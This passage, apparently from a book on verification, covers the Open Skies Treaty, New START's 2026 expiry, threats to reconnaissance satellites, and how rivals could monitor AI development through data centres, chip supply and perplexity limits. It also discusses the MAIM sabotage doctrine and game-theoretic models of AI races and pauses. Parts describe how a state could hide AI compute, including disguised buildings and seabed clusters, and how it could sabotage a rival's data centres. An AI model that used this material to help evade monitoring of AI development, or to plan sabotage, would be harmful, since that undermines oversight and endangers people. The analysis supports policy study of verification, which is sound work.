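Submarines probably did more than satellites to make a first strike unattractive, while satellites did more to correct exaggerated estimates and make arms treaties possible. With satellites but no hidden or well-protected forces, each superpower would have known where to find nearly everything the other needed to retaliate.

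## The Open Skies Treaty and the end of New START, 1989–2026

On 12 May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived the idea of agreed overflights, which Eisenhower had proposed to the Soviets in 1955. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had been photographing each other from orbit for more than 25 years, and neither needed aircraft to find the other's missile silos. But most of their allies had no reconnaissance satellites. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress, these countries saw overflights as a way to partly make up for knowing so much less than the superpowers. In 1991 Hungary and Romania, neighbours with a long history of disputes, agreed without waiting for a larger treaty that each could fly over the other four times a year.

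By letting a rival's military fly over any part of its territory, a government also showed that it would accept scrutiny. Satellite pictures could not show this, because satellites pass overhead whether or not the country below approves. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the negotiators were designing the treaty largely for this "symbolic effect". Agreeing to the flights revealed little about Soviet forces, since American satellites were already overhead, but it was reasonable evidence that Soviet leaders had changed their minds about secrecy.

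Overflights could also help verify the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, which the two alliances signed in November 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and aircraft. *An Open Question* (Frank, 2020) recounts that just before the signing, the Soviet Union moved or reassigned an enormous amount of equipment to put it beyond inspectors' reach. The CFE Treaty had no aerial inspections, so a right to fly anywhere would help the other side observe such equipment.

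NATO members and former members of the Soviet alliance signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992. It took effect in January 2002, after Russia and Belarus ratified it, and eventually had 34 members.

### How an Open Skies flight worked

The *Treaty on Open Skies* gave each member a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept each year, and an active quota, the number it could make. A country's passive quota roughly followed the size of its territory. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Portugal had to accept two. No member's active quota could exceed its passive one, and any two members had equal rights to fly over each other. A single country could use at most half of another's passive quota, which left room for smaller states to fly over Russia as well.

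A country planning a flight gave 72 hours' notice before its aircraft reached an airfield the host had designated. The host could inspect the aircraft and its sensors. It could refuse the proposed route only for safety reasons, such as bad weather, so in principle even its most secret bases could be observed from the air. The visitors had to finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving.

The treaty allowed four kinds of sensor. Still and video cameras could be sharp enough to distinguish objects 30 centimetres apart, but no sharper. That was five to seven times as sharp as the last Corona cameras. The limit was 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar, which works through cloud. All members had to be able to buy every sensor used. On the way to and from the agreed flight, the sensors were covered, and the covers opened only from outside the aircraft. The crew was not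 allowed to record radio signals.

Officers from the host country flew on board to watch the crew. The host could instead supply the aircraft, and the visitors would send representatives. These rules come close to what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, because the host could check for itself what the visitors were able to collect.

After each flight, both sides signed a report, and any member could buy copies of the images. A country with no satellites or suitable aircraft could therefore buy pictures of Russia from an American flight, and Russia could see exactly what the Americans had photographed.

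Three days' notice also gave the host time to move or cover small things, so the flights were better at showing large forces and construction than at catching a careful cheater. Members still flew more than 1,500 of them after 2002, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, which describes the flights as an independent source of intelligence for small and medium-sized European states. Frank reports that more than a dozen took place over Ukraine and Russia in the 17 months after fighting began over Crimea and the Donbas in 2014. Russian officials cited the flights as proof of their openness and published pictures from one of them. The images gave diplomats some common evidence to discuss but did not stop the war.

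### Why Washington and Moscow left

From 2010 Russia barred flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognises as independent states. It argued that the treaty required this buffer along borders with non-members. The other members could hardly agree without conceding that Georgia had lost the regions.

A more serious dispute arose over flights above Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Russia was refurbishing missile bases there, and from 2014 it limited flights over the territory to 500 kilometres, which was too short to see all of it in one flight. Russian officials said earlier flights had zigzagged and disrupted civil aviation. In 2017 the United States responded by limiting Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometres and closing two refuelling bases to Russian aircraft.

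The two governments also argued about cameras. Russia was replacing film with digital equipment, and American critics feared that it would learn more as a result. Stowe-Thurston (2016), in *Maintaining the Treaty on Open Skies*, points out that the new cameras had the same 30-centimetre resolution limit, and that anyone could already buy sharper satellite images, with a resolution of 25 centimetres. In 2018 the United States refused to certify the Russian equipment, then reversed that decision. The disputes halted routine flights that year. According to NTI's chronology, *Treaty on Open Skies*, the Americans resumed their flights over Russia on 21 February 2019.

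On 22 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. He cited the Russian restrictions and said that Russia was using the flights to help target critical infrastructure with conventional missiles. Officials gave no examples and conceded that photographing infrastructure did not break the treaty. They also argued that Russia's invasions of Georgia and Ukraine and its violation of the INF Treaty showed it no longer cared about cooperative security.

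Opponents of withdrawal replied that the United States gained more from the treaty than it gave up. In 2016 it flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, because Russia used most of its flights over Europe. In *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Krepon, 2020), David Koplow, a treaty lawyer at Georgetown University, argued that leaving was a severe blow to America's alliances and its own security. He also questioned whether a president could leave a treaty when Congress objected, since the US Constitution sets out how to join a treaty but not how to leave one.

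Pompeo's argument about targeting was weak, because Russia had its own satellites and could buy sharper pictures than the flights provided. The United States had these alternatives too, so it did not need the flights much either. By leaving, it mainly gave up a way to share evidence with its allies and to keep officers from the two militaries working together. The complaint about Kaliningrad was sounder, because Russia was restricting flights over a place its neighbours had good reason to watch. The treaty had no court to make Russia stop, and its commission of members could act only unanimously.

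The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on 22 November 2020. Russia worried that the remaining members would pass pictures of its territory to Washington, while it could no longer fly over the United States. After President Joe Biden's government declined to rejoin, Putin approved Russia's withdrawal in June 2021, as Rammer (2021) reports in *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*. The withdrawal took effect on 18 December.

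The other 32 members pledged to continue, according to SIPRI, and they still have the treaty's procedures, but they can no longer fly over Russia or the United States. Russia was the country European members most wanted to observe, and they had made the vast majority of their flights over Russia and Belarus.

### What New START added to satellites

By 2021 New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could count most of the launchers but not the warheads on each missile.

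To fill that gap, New START combined satellites with cooperative monitoring. Twice a year each side gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and bases, and it reported changes between lists. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile, count its warheads and compare the result with the number the host had declared. A clause little changed since 1972 barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to monitor what these measures did not cover.

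Inspectors did not need to look at every missile to detect cheating. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on 10 per cent of its missiles. Inspectors who checked ten missiles at random would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one with extra warheads, and if they checked thirty, the chance would be 96 per cent. The country would also have to keep its lists and notifications consistent with everything the satellites could see.

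New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine, though his government said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later stopped sending its own data. Morić and Korda (2025) note in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists report, that the two countries still told each other about missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Otherwise, for the treaty's last three years, each had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

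New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Morić and Korda put the deployed forces at 1,770 American and 1,718 Russian warheads. Both figures exceed the treaty limit, at least partly because New START counted each bomber as carrying a single weapon. Morić and Korda warn that both countries could roughly double their deployed warheads within a few years by loading more onto missiles they already have. Satellites would have trouble detecting the added warheads.

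### What protects verification satellites now

New START's ban on interfering with satellites expired with the rest of the treaty. Most of the earlier bans had already ended. The table updates Krepon's 2010 list of them.

| Agreement with a non-interference clause | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Expired in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Ended in 2002 after the United States withdrew |
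| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Renews every five years unless one side gives notice |
| SALT II (1979) | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ended in 2019 |
| CFE Treaty (1990) | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| START I (1991) | Expired in 2009 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Never entered into force |
| New START (2010) | Expired in 2026 |

In 2020, when New START looked likely to expire the following February, Michael Gleason and Luc Riesbeck expected that its expiry would leave no explicit ban on interfering with reconnaissance satellites anywhere in international law. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty appears to be an exception, provided that neither side has ended it. But it protects satellites only while they help to check that underground nuclear tests stay below 150 kilotons, and that work depends mainly on seismometers. Both sides had in effect stretched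 the 1972 clause to cover all reconnaissance satellites, but a government could hardly do the same with this treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty gives all satellites vaguer protection. Article IX requires countries to act with "due regard" for one another's interests and to consult before doing anything that could cause harmful interference. Gleason and Riesbeck report that many scholars think deliberate interference would break this rule. But the article does not mention verification or define a procedure for settling disputes.

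Satellites were already in some danger while New START was in force. On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile from the ground at one of its own old satellites. The impact left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their capsules. China, the United States and India had destroyed satellites of their own between 2007 and 2019. None of these tests broke the non-interference rule, which covered only the other side's satellites. In 2022 the United States promised to stop such tests, and 155 countries voted for a non-binding United Nations resolution urging others to do the same. Russia and China voted against it.

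Jamming and lasers do less lasting damage and attract less attention. In November 2021 General David Thompson of the US Space Force said that Russia and China were regularly using lasers, radio jammers and cyberattacks against American satellites. If so, Russia was interfering with American satellites while a treaty protected some of them from interference, though Thompson did not say which ones were targeted. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could be legitimate targets. Since the invasion, Russia has also jammed satellite navigation signals in Ukraine and around the Baltic. Most of the known incidents affected communications and navigation. Reconnaissance satellites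 may have been targeted less, or their owners may not have disclosed the incidents.

Gleason and Riesbeck described four possible futures:

- The two governments leave each other's satellites alone without any agreement.
- They sign a separate ban on interference.
- A larger group of countries adopts such a ban, perhaps through the UN Security Council.
- Each side routinely interferes with the other's satellites, even in peacetime.

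By December 2026 nobody had agreed on a new ban on interfering with satellites. The public evidence suggests a mixture of routine interference and unwritten restraint, with frequent jamming but no known case of one country destroying another's satellite. It is hard to be more exact because the United States seldom says publicly when someone has interfered with its satellites, partly for fear of revealing what it can detect.

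Gleason and Riesbeck expected the United States to rely more on its satellites in all four futures, because they would have to replace the lost inspections and data. This part of the forecast came true early, when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. They also expected that without a written ban, commanders in a crisis would be more willing to attack satellites, because their lawyers would no longer consider whether the attack broke a treaty. This second prediction could be tested only in a direct crisis between the two countries.

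They suggested that governments might name the satellites they want to protect and publicly accuse anyone who interferes with them. This would give up some of the vagueness that had suited both sides in 1972, but that vagueness might be less useful to a government that had lost the protection of a treaty.

### Satellites with the other side's help

Morić and Korda propose temporarily replacing New START with "cooperative technical means", in which each country helps the other's satellites observe it. Both sides would keep to the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and renew their promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring, but neither would send inspectors across the border.

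When a satellite was due overhead, the host would open its silo doors to show whether there was a missile inside. It would mark mobile launchers and bombers with codes so an observer could tell whether two pictures showed the same launcher or bomber. To count warheads, the two sides could assume a fixed number on each type of missile, much as New START did with bombers. Or the host could uncover the front of a missile during a satellite pass so the other side could count its re-entry vehicles. Radar satellites would watch for unusual traffic around storage sites.

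This arrangement would avoid much of the trouble inspectors cause, because the host would know what it was showing and when. Morić and Korda think that it would be easier to negotiate than inspections and that an informal version might attract China and other nuclear powers. They cite SALT II, whose limits both superpowers observed until 1986 without inspectors. SALT II is an encouraging precedent for limiting the number of launchers, but a less encouraging one for cooperation, given the dispute over encrypted telemetry.

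Morić and Korda raise the objection that a satellite could not tell a real warhead from a decoy. But decoys would make a force look larger, and a country breaking the limit would want its force to look smaller. Timing is a greater difficulty, because a host that knew when the satellite was coming could display a missile with one warhead and add others later. Inspectors reduced this risk by choosing the missile themselves at short notice, and a satellite system would need a similar safeguard.

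The markings could be difficult because mobile launchers survive by being hard to follow, and a code that helped an observer count them might also help an attacker track them. Russia or China might accept codes that were visible only at a launcher's home base, but a launcher could then disappear from the count whenever it left. Morić and Korda would use artificial intelligence to find and classify bombers, which raises Vaynman's worry that the host would not know what else the software could extract from the same images.

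Commercial satellites would help with some of this, although Gleason and Riesbeck doubted that they could replace the more capable government satellites. Morić and Korda accept that their system would leave some uncertainty but argue that it would still make large-scale cheating expensive. That seems right for new silos or a growing bomber fleet. The system would probably be least effective at detecting warheads added to existing missiles, and adding warheads is the quickest way for either country to expand its deployed force.

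### Talks about a successor

Even a modest agreement needs two willing governments. When New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of an informal understanding that the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue (*How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, 2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

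China has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China has some of the same reasons for caution that the Soviet Union had in 1955. According to Trump, the Chinese asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China stopped building more.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, the first summit of its kind. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration contained no timetable or mention of arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it.

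In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Daryl Kimball, the association's director, noted that the three countries had discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He wanted all five to freeze their forces while the United States and Russia negotiated a full replacement for New START.

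The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no basis for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three. But he said the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer (Kommersant, *Ryabkov*, 2026).

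## What rivals can see of each other's AI projects from outside

The United States, Russia and China have no agreement to inspect one another's AI projects, just as they now have none for their nuclear forces. A state or company that wants to know what a rival is building therefore has to rely mainly on its own monitoring. The easiest thing to look for is compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. The data centres that house them use a great deal of electricity and give off nearly all of it as heat.

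### How to find a data centre

In satellite pictures, the clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work out how this sign becomes harder to see as the building gets smaller. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts. It needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings.

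A site a tenth as large can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and the container looks like any other from the outside.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. That figure comes from a single public study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show where detection stops working, and an intelligence agency may do better. But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000.

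Infrared pictures with fine enough resolution could show whether a site's cooling equipment is warm, and therefore whether the site is running. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that thermal images from Landsat 8, a public American satellite, have a resolution of 100 metres. A 2,000-square-metre building would fill a fifth of one pixel. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, so the same roof would cover more than 150 pixels. But a warm roof shows only that something inside is using power.

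Electricity records can help an outside observer check a suspicious building, but they are less useful for finding one. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less after hours. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also run around the clock, and one estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. The observer would also need the local power company's cooperation, and an owner can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site.

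Researchers can also use supply records to estimate how many AI chips exist and who bought them, because the chips depend on so few suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the sites it has identified hold only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total.

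Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government could probably locate many more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips is a hundred times the number in a 10-megawatt site. Researchers know the total number of AI chips better than they know where the chips are, which was not the case for Soviet missiles in 1961.

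### Could a state hide one under the sea?

Cold seawater is an excellent coolant, and companies have already put small data centres on the seabed. In their September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-class chips this way to evade an agreement limiting AI. Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts and perhaps 75 to 100 steel capsules, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

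Satellites would have little chance of detecting the heat from an underwater data centre once it was running. At a depth of about 35 metres, a current faster than 0.17 metres per second would limit warming at the surface to 0.3 degrees, which is within the sea's natural variation. A lake or sheltered inlet would warm more. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometres, so the microphones would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships and offshore wind farms also hum at the same frequency.

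Building the cluster would be much harder to hide. Few shipyards can make large pressure vessels, and satellites can watch those shipyards. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a large cluster would need.

Repairs would be a problem too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A technician on land can clean or replace a faulty connection, but the owner of an underwater site would have to send ships or install a lot of spare equipment. Teague and colleagues therefore think the seabed is a less likely hiding place than a mine or a building disguised as a factory. Their study suggests that observers should watch shipyards and cable ships as well as finished sites, but its findings are less reassuring about hidden data centres on land.

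### What the building does not reveal

An observer who finds every large data centre will still not know what the chips are computing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the building looks the same either way. During training, the chips exchange huge amounts of data, but this traffic stays on the site's internal network. The owner can cut that network off from the outside world and remove even the weak signs an eavesdropper might otherwise pick up.

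Algorithms are even harder to observe from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed with much less money and less infrastructure than leading American models needed. Someone who judged DeepSeek by its data centres would therefore have underestimated it. Senior officials from two American administrations said R1 had surprised them, according to the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

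Rivals also cannot tell from compute how capable a finished model is. It was similarly hard to learn about the warheads inside a missile from satellite images, but a missile silo had only one use. AI's many uses are partly why Vaynman and Volpe expected it to fall into their "dead zone".

### What could rivals count?

Like missile silos, large data centres are slow to build and stay in one place. An agreement could limit the number of chips at each site, or ban training runs that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals for such a ban, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three of these limits, assuming each chip runs at 40 per cent of an H100's top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

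| H100-class chips | Visible from orbit if nobody hides it? | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Probably not | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Satellites could do much to enforce the highest limit on compute, because a site small enough to escape notice would take many years to exceed it. But a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed the lowest limit in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit. Counting compute may therefore be useful for only a few years.

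In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring the models instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text that it has not seen before:

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n].

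Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and lower perplexity is better. Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the corresponding perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1.

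Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not go beyond a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour to an agreed standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader appeal for such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for a measure of intelligence.

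Perplexity reveals more about a model than a chip count does, but no satellite can measure it. OpenAI calculates its scores on its own internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). Private text is a good choice because a model could score well on public text by having memorised it, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures. He pointed out that the company also tests its models on its own code, so the two companies' scores are not comparable. A common test could solve this, but someone would have to make sure that no company had trained its models on it.

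Kaplan's other objection would remain even with a common test. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, when it learns to predict text, but companies then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to put more effort into the later stage, which Kaplan thought might be "a more dangerous path". The superpowers did something similar after 1972, when they kept to their launcher limits but put more warheads on each missile.

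Kaplan also suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, a proposal The Rupture Brief could not find in either OpenAI essay. Evaluators could check the scores and examine models after reinforcement learning, but this would be cooperative monitoring, with the usual risk that secrets leak to a rival. Pachocki had already accepted some of that risk, acknowledging that his figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Compute is the more practical of the two measures for rivals who do not trust each other, while perplexity would be more useful to companies that already accept inspectors.

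### The threat of sabotage

An observer who knows where a data centre is can also attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this vulnerability could keep the peace. According to the paper, a state that controlled superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage a superintelligence project before it succeeded, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear standoff.

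"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe measures a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the project and might then covertly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. The paper argues that bombing would probably be unnecessary, but it recommends that governments build large data centres far from cities in case it happens.

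MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that it works only if both sides' data centres remain easy to damage, whereas a nuclear power deterred attack by having weapons that would survive one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore favour an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, much as the ABM Treaty kept each side open to retaliation. They estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and argue that rivals could sabotage it during construction.

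MAIM is also a threat of preventive attack, so accurate information may not calm anyone. If a spy confirms that the rival is close to superintelligence, the case for sabotage gets stronger.

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to allow enough observation to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service, and they compare this with the Open Skies Treaty. Eisenhower's 1955 offer is probably the closer parallel, because a government that expects sabotage has much the same reason to refuse observers as Khrushchev had.

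### Arnold's objection and the reply

Arnold thinks MAIM would depend on observations that neither side could make well enough. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a new algorithm can matter as much as a new data centre. Progress may come in sudden jumps that leave no time to confirm what has happened. Many companies and sites contribute, so spies would have to watch them all. Spying can itself provoke a crisis, because information that shows how far a rival has got may also help the spying side catch up.

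American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and order sabotage. Or they might miss a new model design and learn of it only when China was already far ahead. Arnold expects this uncertainty to push both sides towards acting early, because each would know that the other might attack if it thought its rival was close to superintelligence. Schelling looked for this spiral in the 1950s, and unreliable warning makes it more plausible here, as it did with his radar crews.

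Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), agreeing that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict. They deny that this is a fault of MAIM in particular, because any race to superintelligence would frighten states into considering sabotage. An agreed ladder of responses, regular talks and inspections would at least make those reactions more predictable.

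They also think there would usually be time to respond. They most want to deter AI research that runs without people, and in most forecasts they cite, such research would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They don't think a threat needs an exact trigger, either. American generals have never said precisely how bad a cyberattack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has tested the threshold.

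The reply answers Arnold's objection only if states would resort to sabotage anyway, in which case rules for it could prevent some accidents. If states would otherwise only spy and compete, then under a policy of sabotage, mistaken intelligence leads to attacks that might never have happened. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better argument about inspections. Governments have little reason to admit inspectors when secrecy carries no risk, and the threat of sabotage gives them one. But they would have to negotiate the inspections under that same threat, and someone might carry it out before they finished.

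Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the forecast into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will delay the American effort by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States will then back down at 60 per cent. The combined chance is about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but deterrence would require all three steps to happen. Delaney adds that even a successful standoff would last only if each side could verify that the other was not secretly racing.

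He also points out that someone who favoured MAIM might not want AI companies to have the strongest computer security, because weaker security lets a rival see what they are doing. It would also let the rival steal the models.

### When monitoring makes it worth waiting

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), which revises a model from December 2025, offers an explanation of why a government would rush towards a system that it thinks might be disastrous. In the model, two rivals each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human mental work. The first to deploy pays the cost and takes most of the prize, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer equally.

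- V is the value of a safe system.
- π is the chance that it is safe, which rises with more time for research.
- D is each side's loss in a catastrophe.
- I is the cost of deploying first.
- S is the share of the prize that goes to the side that comes second.

The leader's expected payoff is (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is SπV − (1 − π)D. Each side prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is larger. Both payoffs include the catastrophe term (1 − π)D because moving second doesn't protect a side from the leader's mistake. The term cancels out when the payoffs are compared, so a worse catastrophe gives neither side more reason to let the other go first.

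In an invented example, V is 60, π is 0.5, D is 100, I is 10 and S is 0. The leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50. Each would therefore rather lead than follow, though both would be better off if neither deployed.

Now suppose reliable monitoring shows that the rival cannot deploy for several years. A government could then wait during that time without facing the follower's loss of 50. Deploying would mean a loss of 30, while waiting would mean no loss and give the government time to make the system safer.

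The same monitoring can cause a sprint near the end. If it shows that a rival is about to deploy, the other side again has to choose between losing 30 and losing 50, and may rush out an unsafe system. Tan argues for both effects in words, without deriving them from the equations. They follow naturally from the payoffs, but the model can't be used to predict how early the calm would end.

Tan's remedy is to share the prize. In the example, if the second side were sure of about 45 per cent of the prize, neither would gain by going first until the system was worth 220, which is also when the two sides together could expect to benefit. The hard part would be making the winner keep its promise to share, since Tan assumes that the winner dominates everyone else. The model also leaves out the chance that a government could keep its independence after a rival succeeds. If governments think they could,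 they have less reason to rush.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to stop improving their most capable AI systems if each can restart after catching the other cheating. Gan assumes that one country has a six-month lead and that both pause for up to 36 months. During the pause they continue safety research, but they also keep adding computing capacity, which doubles every six months.

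Cheating becomes easier as the lagging country gets more chips. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. Some of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If it started in month 12, it would need only 8.61 months, and in month 24 only 5.74. The leader would then have less than half as much time to notice and respond, even though the gap between the countries' AI systems has not changed.

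Gan assigns each country four payoffs. Keeping the pause is worth C = 2.5, and cheating without being caught in time is worth T = 3.2. Racing openly is worth R = 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6. If monitoring turns up a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the country being cheated has w months to respond, the chance of missing the programme is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

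C ≥ R + e^(−mw)(T − R), or m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

With Gan's numbers, m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch up in secret | Monitoring rate needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
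|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 the countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, 3.45 months of warning are enough and the pause can be sustained until month 31.8. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin. At the original monitoring cost, a two-month delay in restarting moves the switch to racing from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

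These dates depend on illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. Gan, for example, fixes the warning of cheating by the leader at 12 months. If that warning also shrinks as compute grows, the pause may be supportable only to month 12.4. Rivals with equal computing power fare worse, even if one is six months behind, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months at the start. At the original monitoring cost, they could not begin a pause.

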